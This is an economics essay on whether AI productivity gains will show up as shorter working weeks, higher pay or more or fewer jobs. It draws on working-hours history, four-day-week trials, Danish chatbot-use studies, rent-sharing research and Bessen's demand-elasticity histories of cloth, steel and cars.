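Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, collected the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming. The table gives their figures for four countries.

| Hours per week | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| Britain | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
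| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 |
| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 43.8 | 39.0 |

The decline in working hours looks much less smooth over shorter periods than in the long-run averages. Nearly half of the American fall between 1870 and 1990 came in the 16 years after 1913, when hours fell by about 1.2 per cent a year, roughly three times the long-run pace. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because Huberman and Minns had to join different sources around 1929. But several European countries passed eight-hour laws at the end of the First World War, and a gradual change in preferences would not produce such a sudden cut.

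Whether American working hours stalled after the Second World War depends on the measure. The full-time week stopped falling at a little under 40 hours. Average weekly hours per worker kept falling, by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015 in Boppart and Krusell's data, and part-time work explains a good deal of the decline. Hours per person of working age did not fall, because many more women took paid jobs.

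Europeans kept shortening the week and also took more days off. Gilmore counts these as the two main parts of the long decline in working time. Huberman and Minns trace the gap in hours between Europe and the New World to before 1913. They attribute it to faster wage growth, less inequality and more political power for workers in Europe, measured by the percentage of men who could vote. Belgium, for example, adopted universal male suffrage in 1893 and then passed a series of laws that shortened the week. These factors do not explain the whole gap, because New World workers in 1870 worked longer even at the same income. Huberman and Minns attribute some of the remainder to culture.

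### Why employers rarely offer a shorter week

Some costs of employing a person do not depend on hours worked, including recruitment, training, supervision and, in the US, health insurance. Suppose these come to $10,000 a year per employee, and a firm with 100 people working 1,800 hours a year each becomes a third more productive. To produce the same output, it needs 135,000 hours of work. It can get them from 75 people on the old schedule or from all 100 working 1,350 hours each, but keeping everyone costs $250,000 a year more, even at the same hourly pay. A firm with expensive equipment also has a reason to keep hours long, unless it can add a shift.

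Overtime rules, by contrast, encourage employers to hire rather than lengthen hours. The American rule requires them to pay at least one and a half times the normal wage beyond 40 hours a week. An extra hour from a worker on $30 an hour then costs $45, so hiring someone new is cheaper unless the fixed costs of doing so exceed $15 per hour worked. But the rule exempts most salaried managers and professionals, who are among the people most likely to use AI at work. The economist Stephen Trejo found in 1991 that employers also offset part of the premium by paying lower basic wages.

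Shorter hours are also hard to coordinate. A lawyer who finishes early on Friday still has to answer clients and colleagues who are still working. A firm that closes on Fridays may lose business to competitors that stay open, although none would lose business if they all closed. This is the best economic argument for setting hours by law or by industry-wide contract.

### How laws and contracts cut the week

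American unions campaigned for shorter days long before they had much power to win them. Several hundred thousand workers struck for an eight-hour day in May 1886, mostly without lasting success. Huberman and Minns cite research that found that such campaigns had little direct effect on employers. They point instead to immigration, which supplied workers willing to work long hours. The steel industry gave up its 12-hour day only in the 1920s, under political pressure and after immigration had fallen.

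In 1933 the US Senate passed a bill for a 30-hour week, but it never became law. Congress instead passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, which phased in the 40-hour threshold by 1940. By 1938 the Depression had already cut the full-time week to 37.3 hours on Huberman and Minns's figures, so the Act probably did more to stop the week from returning to 48 hours than to shorten it.

The best-known modern test is in France, where two laws, in 1998 and 2000, cut the standard week from 39 to 35 hours to create jobs. Most workers kept their monthly pay, which raises hourly pay by 11.4 per cent when hours fall from 39 to 35, so the government gave employers payroll-tax cuts.

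The French labour ministry's researchers estimated that shorter hours created about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, mostly by comparing firms that cut hours early with firms that did not. But the firms that cut hours early had volunteered, and many received subsidies in return for promising to hire, so the estimate mixes the effect of shorter hours with the effects of the subsidies and of differences between the firms.

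Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer (2009) made a cleaner comparison, between Alsace-Moselle and the rest of France. Alsace-Moselle has two more public holidays, which employers there could count towards the cut to a 35-hour week, so hours fell by less. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown faster elsewhere in France, but the study found no significant difference. Jennifer Hunt (1999) found a similar result in Germany, where unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from 1985. Actual hours fell almost one for one with standard hours, hourly pay rose to compensate, and employment did not rise.

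The French and German cuts gave people more time off, which was worth having, but there is little sign that they spread work among more people. Government policy can still affect hours. *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (Henning, 2019) uses New Zealand's history to argue that Huberman and Minns are too pessimistic about such policies outside Europe.

More recent bargaining has produced modest cuts in hours and many options to trade pay for time. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won its members the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, with less pay. Some groups, such as shift workers and people caring for relatives, could also swap a new annual bonus for eight days off, and well over 100,000 did. The union's 2023 agreement for steelworkers in north-western Germany lets plants cut the working week from 35 to 32 hours to protect jobs, with partial compensation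 for lost pay.

Icelandic unions won shorter hours for most of the workforce after public-sector trials in 2015–19, though the cut was often less than an hour a week. In the US, the car workers' union asked for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay in its 2023 strike but settled for large raises instead. In September 2025 the Spanish parliament voted down a bill for a 37.5-hour week.

### What happens to the time AI saves

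Surveys find that AI saves its users some time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of workers surveyed in March 2026 said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. Among those who had used it in the previous week, a quarter estimated that their work would have taken less than an hour longer without it, and 31 per cent estimated one to two hours longer. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports growing time savings in a quarterly survey of American workers. These findings do not show whether anyone worked shorter hours as a result.

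The best evidence on how AI changes the working week comes from a six-month experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, a random selection of whom got access to Copilot in their email, meeting and writing software. The software logged what people did, so the results do not rely on memory. Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours on average, and regular use cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent.

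The larger figure assumes Copilot had no effect on people who had access but rarely used it. The number of email conversations people replied to barely changed, so they handled about as much email in less time.

Time in meetings and in Word did not fall. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, whereas shorter meetings require everyone to agree. They tested this by comparing workers who had more colleagues with Copilot to those who had fewer, and found no significant difference. But the test was weak, because even in the group with more, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had access.

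The experiment did not measure total working time. Most of the saved time appeared as longer stretches without email during the normal workday, about four hours a week more for regular users, who may have spent that time on other work. The closest evidence of a shorter week is that regular users spent about 50 minutes less on email outside working hours, a small gain in free time. Danish payroll data show no effect of AI on hours.

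A Korean survey suggests that workers keep some of the time AI saves them without telling anyone. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 workers in mid-2025 how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took and how much they produced. People who had used AI in the previous week reported 3.8 per cent less active working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time they saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as breaks and idle time at work.

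If AI makes jobs easier without changing paid hours or output, official statistics would miss the gain because measured productivity would stay flat. People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after allowing for changes in output.

However, the figures only partly support the conclusion. Idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, but it would have risen by about three points if workers had spent all the saved time idle. Suh and Oh also rely on workers' own estimates of their output, and 36 per cent of users said it had fallen. Random errors in such answers push a correlation towards zero, so some of the saved time may well have turned into output that the survey could not detect.

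Other research points to longer hours. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did on one day. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. They scored each occupation's AI exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, weekly hours rose by 3.75 more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Over the whole 20 years, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours a week, or about half that when they compared each occupation only with itself over time.

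Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the longer hours: AI makes an hour of work more valuable, it helps employers monitor staff, and workers with little bargaining power get too little of the gain to afford more leisure. Hours rose most where a few employers dominate local hiring and where firms face strong competition for customers. This fits the income effect, since workers who don't receive the gains have no extra income to spend on free time.

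It is hard to believe, though, that ChatGPT caused the 3.75-hour increase. The data include only one year after its release, when few people used it much at work, and the average American workweek did not lengthen in 2023. The survey also interviews different people each year, and exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, where hours were still changing after the pandemic. The estimates are better evidence that people in AI-exposed jobs work long hours than that AI lengthened their hours.

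A smaller study shows how AI could lengthen the working day. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts that employees, without being ordered to, took on tasks that others used to do, sent prompts at lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI jobs running at once. The study covered a single company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this is, and technology workers are probably unusually keen on AI.

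At home, people seem to take the gain as leisure. *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, a study of American browsing data from 2021 to 2024, found that households that adopted AI spent more time on leisure browsing and no less on productive tasks. Employers may well be the reason the same doesn't happen at work. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reported that companies were keeping working hours the same even where AI had cut eight hours of work to two.

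### Four-day-week trials

A few employers have cut hours without cutting pay. In the largest British trial, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees did so in the second half of 2022, and 56 chose to continue when it ended. Revenue was roughly stable among those that supplied figures. The average working week fell by about four hours, half the reduction a full day off would give.

A larger study by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) covered 141 organisations in six countries, including Britain. It found less burnout, better health and higher job satisfaction among their workers than at 12 companies that kept their usual week.

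All the employers in the trials had volunteered, and they spent weeks beforehand cutting meetings and reorganising work. Most were small, and many did office work. An employer that expected to lose money from a shorter week would not have signed up, so the trials show that some firms can shorten the week but are weak evidence about the average firm. A six-month trial also cannot show whether wages grow more slowly afterwards. In the US, which has about six million employers, *AI and the 4 Day Workweek*, a campaign group's article, counts nearly 300 companies with a 32-hour week, almost all of them privately held.

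Examples linking AI to shorter hours come mainly from individual companies. Convictional, a small software firm, gave its staff Fridays off in 2025, and its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, credited AI tools. This is an anecdote from within the software industry, and without a comparison group nobody can separate AI's contribution from the time firms usually save by cutting meetings.

### Could shorter hours absorb a very large gain?

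The economist Dean Baker thinks that people who expect AI to destroy most jobs have forgotten that the length of the working week can change. The economist Alex Tabarrok made the same point to Fortune, saying that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same in terms of hours. Baker (2026), *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, starts from 150 million Americans each working 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. It argues that if AI raises productivity by a third in ten years and output does not grow, a shorter work year could keep everyone employed.

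Baker puts the new total at 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker, but that would take a productivity gain of 50 per cent. A gain of one third leaves 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 each. The correction helps the argument, because Baker's own figure for Germany is 1,330 hours, and Germany is a rich country with a functioning economy. (Germany's average is low partly because so many Germans work part-time.)

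In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, Baker proposes shortening working hours by starting overtime pay at 34 or 36 hours a week, raising the premium from 50 to 75 per cent and requiring paid holidays.

The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a huge productivity gain need not cause mass unemployment. The post-war boom is a good test of whether the adjustment would happen, because a rise of one third in ten years is 2.9 per cent a year, almost exactly the rate of 1947–73. Output per hour doubled over that period, so by 1973 Americans could have had 1947 living standards on a 20-hour week. Instead, whether or not by choice, they got higher output, and unemployment stayed low because people bought it. A gain of this size therefore does not require shorter hours unless demand stops growing.

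If productivity rose by a third over a decade and demand stopped growing, the work year would have to fall by 25 per cent, from 1,800 hours to 1,350. At the post-war rate, with a tenth of the gain going to time off, it would fall only to about 1,750 hours. At the rate of the 1920s, it would fall to about 1,700. Even if the exceptional cuts of 1913–29 were repeated for ten years, it would fall to about 1,600, less than half the way to 1,350.

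Pay is the other difficulty. If productivity rises by a third, workers can cut their hours by a quarter without losing income only if the whole gain goes into hourly pay. At the latest year's pass-through of about 30 per cent, hourly pay would rise by about 9 per cent, and the shorter year would leave workers with nearly a fifth less income, which few would vote for.

Baker (2026) argues in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* that institutions decide how the gains are shared, and that the most important are unions, which now represent just over 6 per cent of private-sector workers. But the far stronger post-war unions did not shorten the week either. When members of the car workers' union campaigned in the 1950s for 30 hours' work at 40 hours' pay, their president, Walter Reuther, opposed them, and the union went on bargaining mainly for wages, pensions and health insurance.

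## Whether gains become higher pay

A productivity gain can raise workers' hourly pay in two ways. Firms across the economy may compete for workers and bid up wages, or a single firm may share its extra profit with its staff.

### Competition and rent sharing

Suppose AI raises the value of an hour's work at most firms. Hiring at the old wage becomes more profitable, so firms bid against each other for a limited number of workers. Wages rise until another hour of work costs about as much as it brings in. They also rise for people whose own productivity has not grown, such as hairdressers.

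Whether productivity gains raise pay depends on the value of one more hour of work, which economists call the marginal product of labour. This value can fall even as output per hour rises. If a firm hands half its tasks to software, output per remaining hour rises a lot, but the firm may have less use for an extra worker than before. In that case, competition will not raise wages.

Economists call the other route rent sharing. A rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. In a perfectly competitive labour market, no firm would share it, because it could hire as many people as it wanted at the going wage. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, explain rent sharing by workers' different tastes for workplaces. Some people would work at a firm for less because they like its location or their colleagues. To grow, the firm has to offer more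 to attract people who are less keen to work there, and if it can't tell the two groups apart, it has to pay everyone more.

More productive firms pay better, but that alone does not prove that they share rents with workers. Heckman (2023), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, a set of lecture slides on the review by Card and colleagues, cites American data in which the gaps between establishments in pay and in productivity have followed similar trends. At face value, this means that pay rises one for one with an establishment's productivity. But the most productive establishments may have hired workers with more skills, who would earn more anywhere.

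Researchers who match individual workers to their employers' accounts find much less sharing. In the studies that Card and colleagues reviewed, a 10 per cent rise in value added (what a firm earns after paying its suppliers) per worker goes with a pay rise of only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Patents offer a cleaner test, because they give some firms a sudden gain that similar firms miss. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) linked American patent applications to the tax records of firms and workers, then compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. Workers received roughly 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus that a patent created.

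People who had worked at the firm since the year of the application captured about twice the average share of the gains, and most of the money went to men and to workers in the top half of the earnings distribution. Pay for new hires did not change. The simplest version of the tastes explanation predicts raises for new hires too, because the firm raises pay to attract them. Kline and colleagues think senior workers got more because they are the most expensive to replace.

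### What a 5 per cent gain in one firm would be worth

The 100-person firm from the start earns $400,000 a week after paying its suppliers, and pays its staff $60 an hour for 4,000 hours. If AI raises its productivity by 5 per cent, and it keeps the same staff and sells the extra output at the old price, it earns $20,000 more a week. The table shows how much of that would reach the staff.

| Assumption | Extra pay per week | Hourly pay | Raise |
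|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate in Card and colleagues' review | $600 | $60.15 | 0.25 per cent |
| Highest estimate in the review | $1,800 | $60.45 | 0.75 per cent |
| 30 cents per dollar, as with patents | $6,000 | $61.50 | 2.5 per cent |
| Full pass-through | $12,000 | $63.00 | 5 per cent |

In the patent case, raises differ greatly between new and existing staff, which the average doesn't show. If half the staff are new and get no raise, the others get an extra $3 an hour, or 5 per cent.

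Evidence from patents probably overstates how much a typical AI-using firm would share with its workers. A patent protects its owner from direct competition for years, whereas any rival can subscribe to the same chatbot. Once several firms have the same savings, they will tend to cut prices, leaving less extra profit to share. The lower estimates therefore seem a better guide for most firms. They imply a raise of under 1 per cent, which few people would notice in a yearly pay review. Raises close to 5 per cent need the competitive route, which requires productivity to rise at many firms at once.

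### Has American pay stopped following productivity?

Economists have argued for decades about whether the competitive route still works in the United States. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, publishes the best-known evidence that it does not. By its figures, productivity rose by 61.8 per cent from 1979 to 2020, while a typical worker's hourly pay rose by 17.5 per cent. It measures typical pay as the average for production and non-supervisory employees, who make up about four fifths of the private-sector workforce.

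Much of the gap between productivity and pay depends on how one measures pay. If five people earn $20, $25, $30, $45 and $80 an hour, and only the best-paid person gets a raise, to $100, average pay rises by 10 per cent while median pay, the pay of the person in the middle, stays at $30. Top salaries have grown much faster than the rest since the 1970s, so average pay has stayed much closer to productivity than median pay has.

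Benefits make up about 30 per cent of what private employers spend on compensation. Over the long run they have grown faster than wages, mainly because health insurance has become more expensive, so leaving them out widens the measured gap between productivity and pay. The Institute rightly includes them, though a worker whose insurance premium goes up may not feel any richer.

The choice of price index is less obvious. Consumer prices have generally risen faster than the prices of what businesses produce, and in 2024 that difference explained nearly all of the gap between productivity and average pay. Consumer prices are the right choice for judging living standards, but output prices should be used to test whether employers still pay workers in line with what they produce, as the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008. Adjusted for output prices and including benefits, average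 pay grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1970 and 2006, against 1.9 per cent for productivity.

The two sides therefore disagree more about which question matters than about the facts. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Institute estimated in 2015 that rising inequality, including the shift of income from pay to profits, explained over two thirds of the gap since 1973, and that the difference between the price indexes explained the rest. Feldstein's choices leave most of the inequality out of the comparison, because an average doesn't depend on how the money is divided.

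Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2018) asked instead whether pay grows faster when productivity does. Using American data for 1973–2016, they found that each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in both average and median pay. For production and non-supervisory workers, the group in the Institute's figures, the extra pay growth was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

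This can be true even though the gap keeps widening. Suppose typical pay always grows one percentage point more slowly than productivity. When productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, pay stagnates, and when it grows by 3 per cent, pay grows by 2. The gap widens at the same rate in both cases, but workers are far better off in the second. Stansbury and Summers calculated that median pay would have been about 40 per cent higher by the mid-2010s if productivity had kept growing at its post-war pace, and about a third higher if the ratio of average to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level.

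If the relationship holds, an AI boom that added a percentage point to yearly productivity growth would raise the median worker's pay by 7 to 10 per cent over ten years, compared with no boom. That is much more than the rent-sharing estimates imply, because it includes the effect of competition. But Stansbury and Summers measured an average over four decades of mixed technologies, and a technology that mostly replaces people could have a weaker link to pay.

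### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

The best direct evidence on AI and pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers about AI use to earnings records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI: teaching, journalism, accounting, software development, law, marketing, human resources, financial advice, customer service, IT support and office administration. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey, and Statistics Denmark matched nearly all of them to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

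Only about a fifth of those invited are in the final sample, which would bias the results if AI enthusiasts were more likely to respond. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the size of the prize for taking part. Larger prizes raised participation, but the answers were much the same.

Nearly two thirds of the workers had used a chatbot at work. These users estimated how many minutes it saved on the days they used it, and Humlum and Vestergaard combined the estimates with how often each person used it. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in the Danish 37-hour week. Teachers saved 0.7 per cent and marketing professionals 6.1 per cent. Of those who saved time, 85 per cent said they spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks.

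Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged AI use and 4 per cent if it did not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so AI cannot be the reason. To test whether the difference grew after the release, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in users' pay with the change for non-users whose employers did not encourage AI. By December 2024, users' pay had not risen relative to that of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent.

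The result was the same for daily chatbot users, for those who said they saved more than an hour a day and for those whose employers provided both training and a company chatbot. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. In line with the records, 97.7 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

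Users changed occupation more often than non-users, especially into IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other Danish workers. This difference can't all be credited to AI, because people often change jobs for a raise, and most of the Danes in the comparison had not changed jobs.

### How much the Danish result rules out

An effect of 2 per cent on pay would be large relative to the time saved, which was only about 3 per cent. The data rule out the 3 per cent raise users would have received if all of that saving had turned into pay, but not the 1.5 per cent raise they would have received if half had. At the 10 per cent pass-through typical of rent-sharing studies, the raise would be 0.3 per cent, far too small to detect.

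In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of the time saved turned into higher earnings, with the higher figure applying where employers encouraged AI. The estimate comes from comparing how much time people said they had saved with how much they thought chatbots had changed their pay. The researchers warned that the payroll data were not precise enough to confirm it.

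The two versions differ in other ways:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll data end in | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Time saved by users | 2.8 per cent of hours | 3.0 per cent of hours |
| Effects on earnings ruled out | Above 1 per cent | Above 2 per cent |
| Pass-through | 3 to 7 per cent, from workers' own estimates | No rate in the main analysis; users put the effect on their pay at 0.05 to 0.19 per cent on average |
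| Comparison group | All non-users | Non-users whose employers did not encourage AI |

The 2026 estimates still centre on zero, so the looser bound does not mean that an effect is emerging. Humlum and Vestergaard also changed their method, for example by allowing for each worker's usual level of pay.

If competition among employers had raised wages for a whole occupation, users and non-users would both have gained, and comparing them would not have revealed the increase. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings stayed at about 20 per cent. Nearly all the non-users also said that AI had not affected their pay. These checks are evidence only against large effects. If all the time saved had turned into pay across the occupations, their share would have risen to only about 20.4 per cent, which would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

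### The American evidence

American data seem to show the opposite. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They measured an occupation's AI exposure by the share of its tasks that appeared in a sample of several million prompts to Anthropic's Claude, and counted occupations above the median as exposed. They compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose earnings had followed the same path before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 more in exposed occupations than in the comparison mixes, in 2010 prices, while unemployment barely changed.

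That effect is implausibly large. It is about $130 a week in 2025 prices, roughly a tenth of the median full-time worker's pay. The time savings reported in Denmark were a few per cent, too small to raise pay that much even if workers had received the whole value of the time they saved.

A change in the survey may explain part of the result. To protect privacy, the public data cap very high earnings. Until April 2024 everyone who earned more than $2,884 a week was recorded as earning $2,884, and since then they have been recorded as earning the average of the top 3 per cent. A lawyer on $5,000 a week would seem to get a large raise in 2024 even if her pay had not changed. Exposed occupations pay more on average, so they probably have more people above the cap. The sharp rise in their earnings came mainly in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the change but do not describe any correction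 for it.

The mix of workers may also have changed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in payroll records that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell among 22- to 25-year-olds but grew among their older colleagues. That shift alone would raise average pay in those jobs.

These payroll records, which offer some of the best evidence on pay by age, show little difference in pay growth between more and less exposed jobs, for young or older workers. Employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than paying them less. Firms usually respond this way when they need less labour, because pay cuts are bad for morale. By contrast, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, found that pay and employment rose more in exposed sectors, particularly for young and highly educated workers. The first study compares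 jobs and the second compares sectors, and their results for young people have yet to be reconciled. Neither offers good evidence that AI has already raised the typical worker's pay by a lot.

### Will pay catch up?

One reason for optimism is that pay moves slowly. Most of the Danish workers negotiate their pay once a year, so by December 2024 they had had about two chances to ask for a raise since ChatGPT's release. But most of the company chatbots, training courses and policies encouraging AI use arrived between the surveys of late 2023 and late 2024, so many workers had had only one pay round, or none, since their employer adopted AI.

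Rigid pay cannot be the only explanation, though. Among workers under a collective agreement, 96 per cent of teachers have centrally set wages, while practically all software developers negotiate with their own employer. If pay scales were holding back raises, developers should have done better than teachers, especially since they also saved far more time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between the two groups.

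It may matter more that employers cannot see the gain. About 40 per cent of the Danish workers whose employers had done nothing to promote AI had used a chatbot at work. A manager who does not know that a report took two hours instead of four has no reason to pay more for it, and the employee may prefer to keep quiet, as the Korean workers with more idle time seem to have done. Employers should see more of the gain once they buy AI tools themselves, because they can then track who uses them and what the staff produce.

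But managers who can see the gain may keep it. In a competitive labour market, workers should be paid for skills they can take to another employer, such as using chatbots well, but not for gains that come from the firm's own investment. As AI moves from chatbots that people pick up on their own to systems that companies build into their operations, more of the gain will probably come from firms' investment. Workers' own estimates in the 2025 Danish version suggest the reverse, with higher pass-through where employers encouraged AI, but even there it was only 7 per cent.

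Workers may also take part of the gain as an easier job. If a chatbot does the dull parts, they may be content to stay at the same pay, which would save their employer money on raises and recruitment.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame slow wage growth on policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining power, such as those behind the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They think technology has had little to do with it, and that the best AI policy is therefore to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

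Stansbury and Summers provide some support for the first half of this argument. If technology had caused the gap between productivity and pay, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity grew fastest, and they found little sign of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work points the other way, because automation can reduce workers' share of income even when it adds little to productivity.

About 65 per cent of Danish workers belong to a union and collective agreements cover 81 per cent, yet chatbot users there got no measurable raise. This suggests that strong unions do not turn a 3 per cent time saving into measurably higher pay within two years. It does not refute Bivens and Zipperer, because unions tend to win raises for everyone in an occupation, and the Danish study would have missed those.

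AI may change who has bargaining power. In the patent study, the money went to senior workers, whom firms found hardest to replace. In experiments, chatbots have consistently helped less experienced workers most. If a newcomer with a chatbot can do much of what a ten-year veteran does, the veteran becomes easier to replace and has less bargaining power, even though both produce more. The newcomer may gain, as the Danish workers who moved into better-paid occupations perhaps did, but only if firms still hire newcomers.

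## Whether gains mean fewer or more jobs

Whether a productivity gain adds or removes jobs depends largely on the elasticity of demand, as the example of the 100-person firm showed, and elasticity matters more when the gain is larger.

### When a lower price creates jobs

Take a trade that employs 1,000 people, such as translation. Suppose AI doubles what each of them produces per hour, and competition forces the price down by half. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to about 2.8 times their old level, and the trade needs about 1,410 people at the same weekly hours. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent, and about 710 people can do the work. For small changes:

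> growth in jobs = (elasticity of demand − 1) × productivity growth

A trade gains jobs only if the lower price makes customers spend more on it in total. The dividing line is a price elasticity of demand of one, because customers then spend the same total as before, and the same revenue pays for the same number of people at the same pay.

This assumes that the whole productivity gain is passed on in lower prices, which is optimistic. If wages are 60 per cent of the cost of a translation and AI halves only the wage cost, the price falls by 30 per cent. Sales still have to double to keep everyone employed, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.9. If the owners also keep half of the saving, the elasticity has to be more than 4.

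Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that demand can save jobs even when AI does most of the work. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". That is possible only if output grows tenfold. Customers would have to spend as much in total as before, even though each unit cost a tenth of the old price.

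AI exposure scores cannot show whether productivity gains will mean fewer or more jobs, because they describe tasks but don't account for how demand responds to lower prices. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that the exposure measures in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) have this limitation. Employment could therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another that is equally exposed.

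### Cloth, steel and cars

The economist James Bessen showed in *AI and Jobs* (2018) that productivity gains can add jobs in an industry and later cut them. In the nineteenth century, machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth by 98 per cent, so a weaver produced about 50 times as much per hour. Yet American mills employed more and more people until the early twentieth century. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned very few clothes, and they bought much more as it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century they had plenty of clothes and bought little more when prices fell further, so jobs disappeared as productivity kept rising.

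Steel and cars followed the same path later. Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand near the start and the end of each history:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | about 2.1 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | about 3.5 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | about 6.8 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, jobs grow by about 3.3 per cent a year at an elasticity of 2.1 and shrink by about 2.9 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.02.

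Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. At a high price, only the most valuable uses are worth paying for. Sales rise sharply when the price falls enough to make many ordinary uses worthwhile, and after that few unmet wants remain.

The estimates come from fitting a simple model to a century or more of data, during which incomes also rose, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Imports also explain some of the later job losses, but they cannot have started the decline in American steel employment, which peaked in the early 1950s, when the country still exported more steel than it imported. The general pattern seems solid for these three industries, but we can only guess whether it applies to services such as legal advice or software.

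The American information sector shows how hard it is to tell whether productivity gains will mean more or fewer jobs in an industry. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that the sector's inflation-adjusted output rose 35 per cent between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, while its payrolls shrank 10 per cent. Output per job therefore rose by half. Output grew very fast by normal standards, but not fast enough to keep everyone employed.

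This looks like a demand elasticity below one, at about 0.7 if prices fell as fast as productivity rose. But firms may have kept part of the gain as profit instead of cutting prices, which would have given demand less chance to respond. Sales would also have grown somewhat without price cuts. And the sector had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the job losses were probably unrelated to AI.

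### Jobs outside the trade

A trade that loses jobs can still add to employment elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people process invoices at a cost of $50,000 each, and AI doubles their productivity. If nobody wants more invoices processed, 500 people lose their jobs and customers save $25 million a year. If customers spend all of it on things that also cost $50,000 per job, such as building work or restaurant meals, they create 500 jobs. If only 60 per cent of that spending goes to workers' pay, they create 300 at first, and any further jobs depend on how owners and suppliers spend their share.

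David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018) looked for such effects in 28 industries across 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Because growth can itself make an industry more productive, they used the productivity of the same industry in other countries.

They found that productivity growth reduced employment in the industry where it occurred. On average, demand in these countries was not elastic enough to keep the jobs, which fits the later part of Bessen's histories. But employment rose in the industries that bought the cheaper products, as when carmakers buy cheaper steel. It also rose across the economy because higher total income led to more spending. Together, these gains more than made up for the losses.

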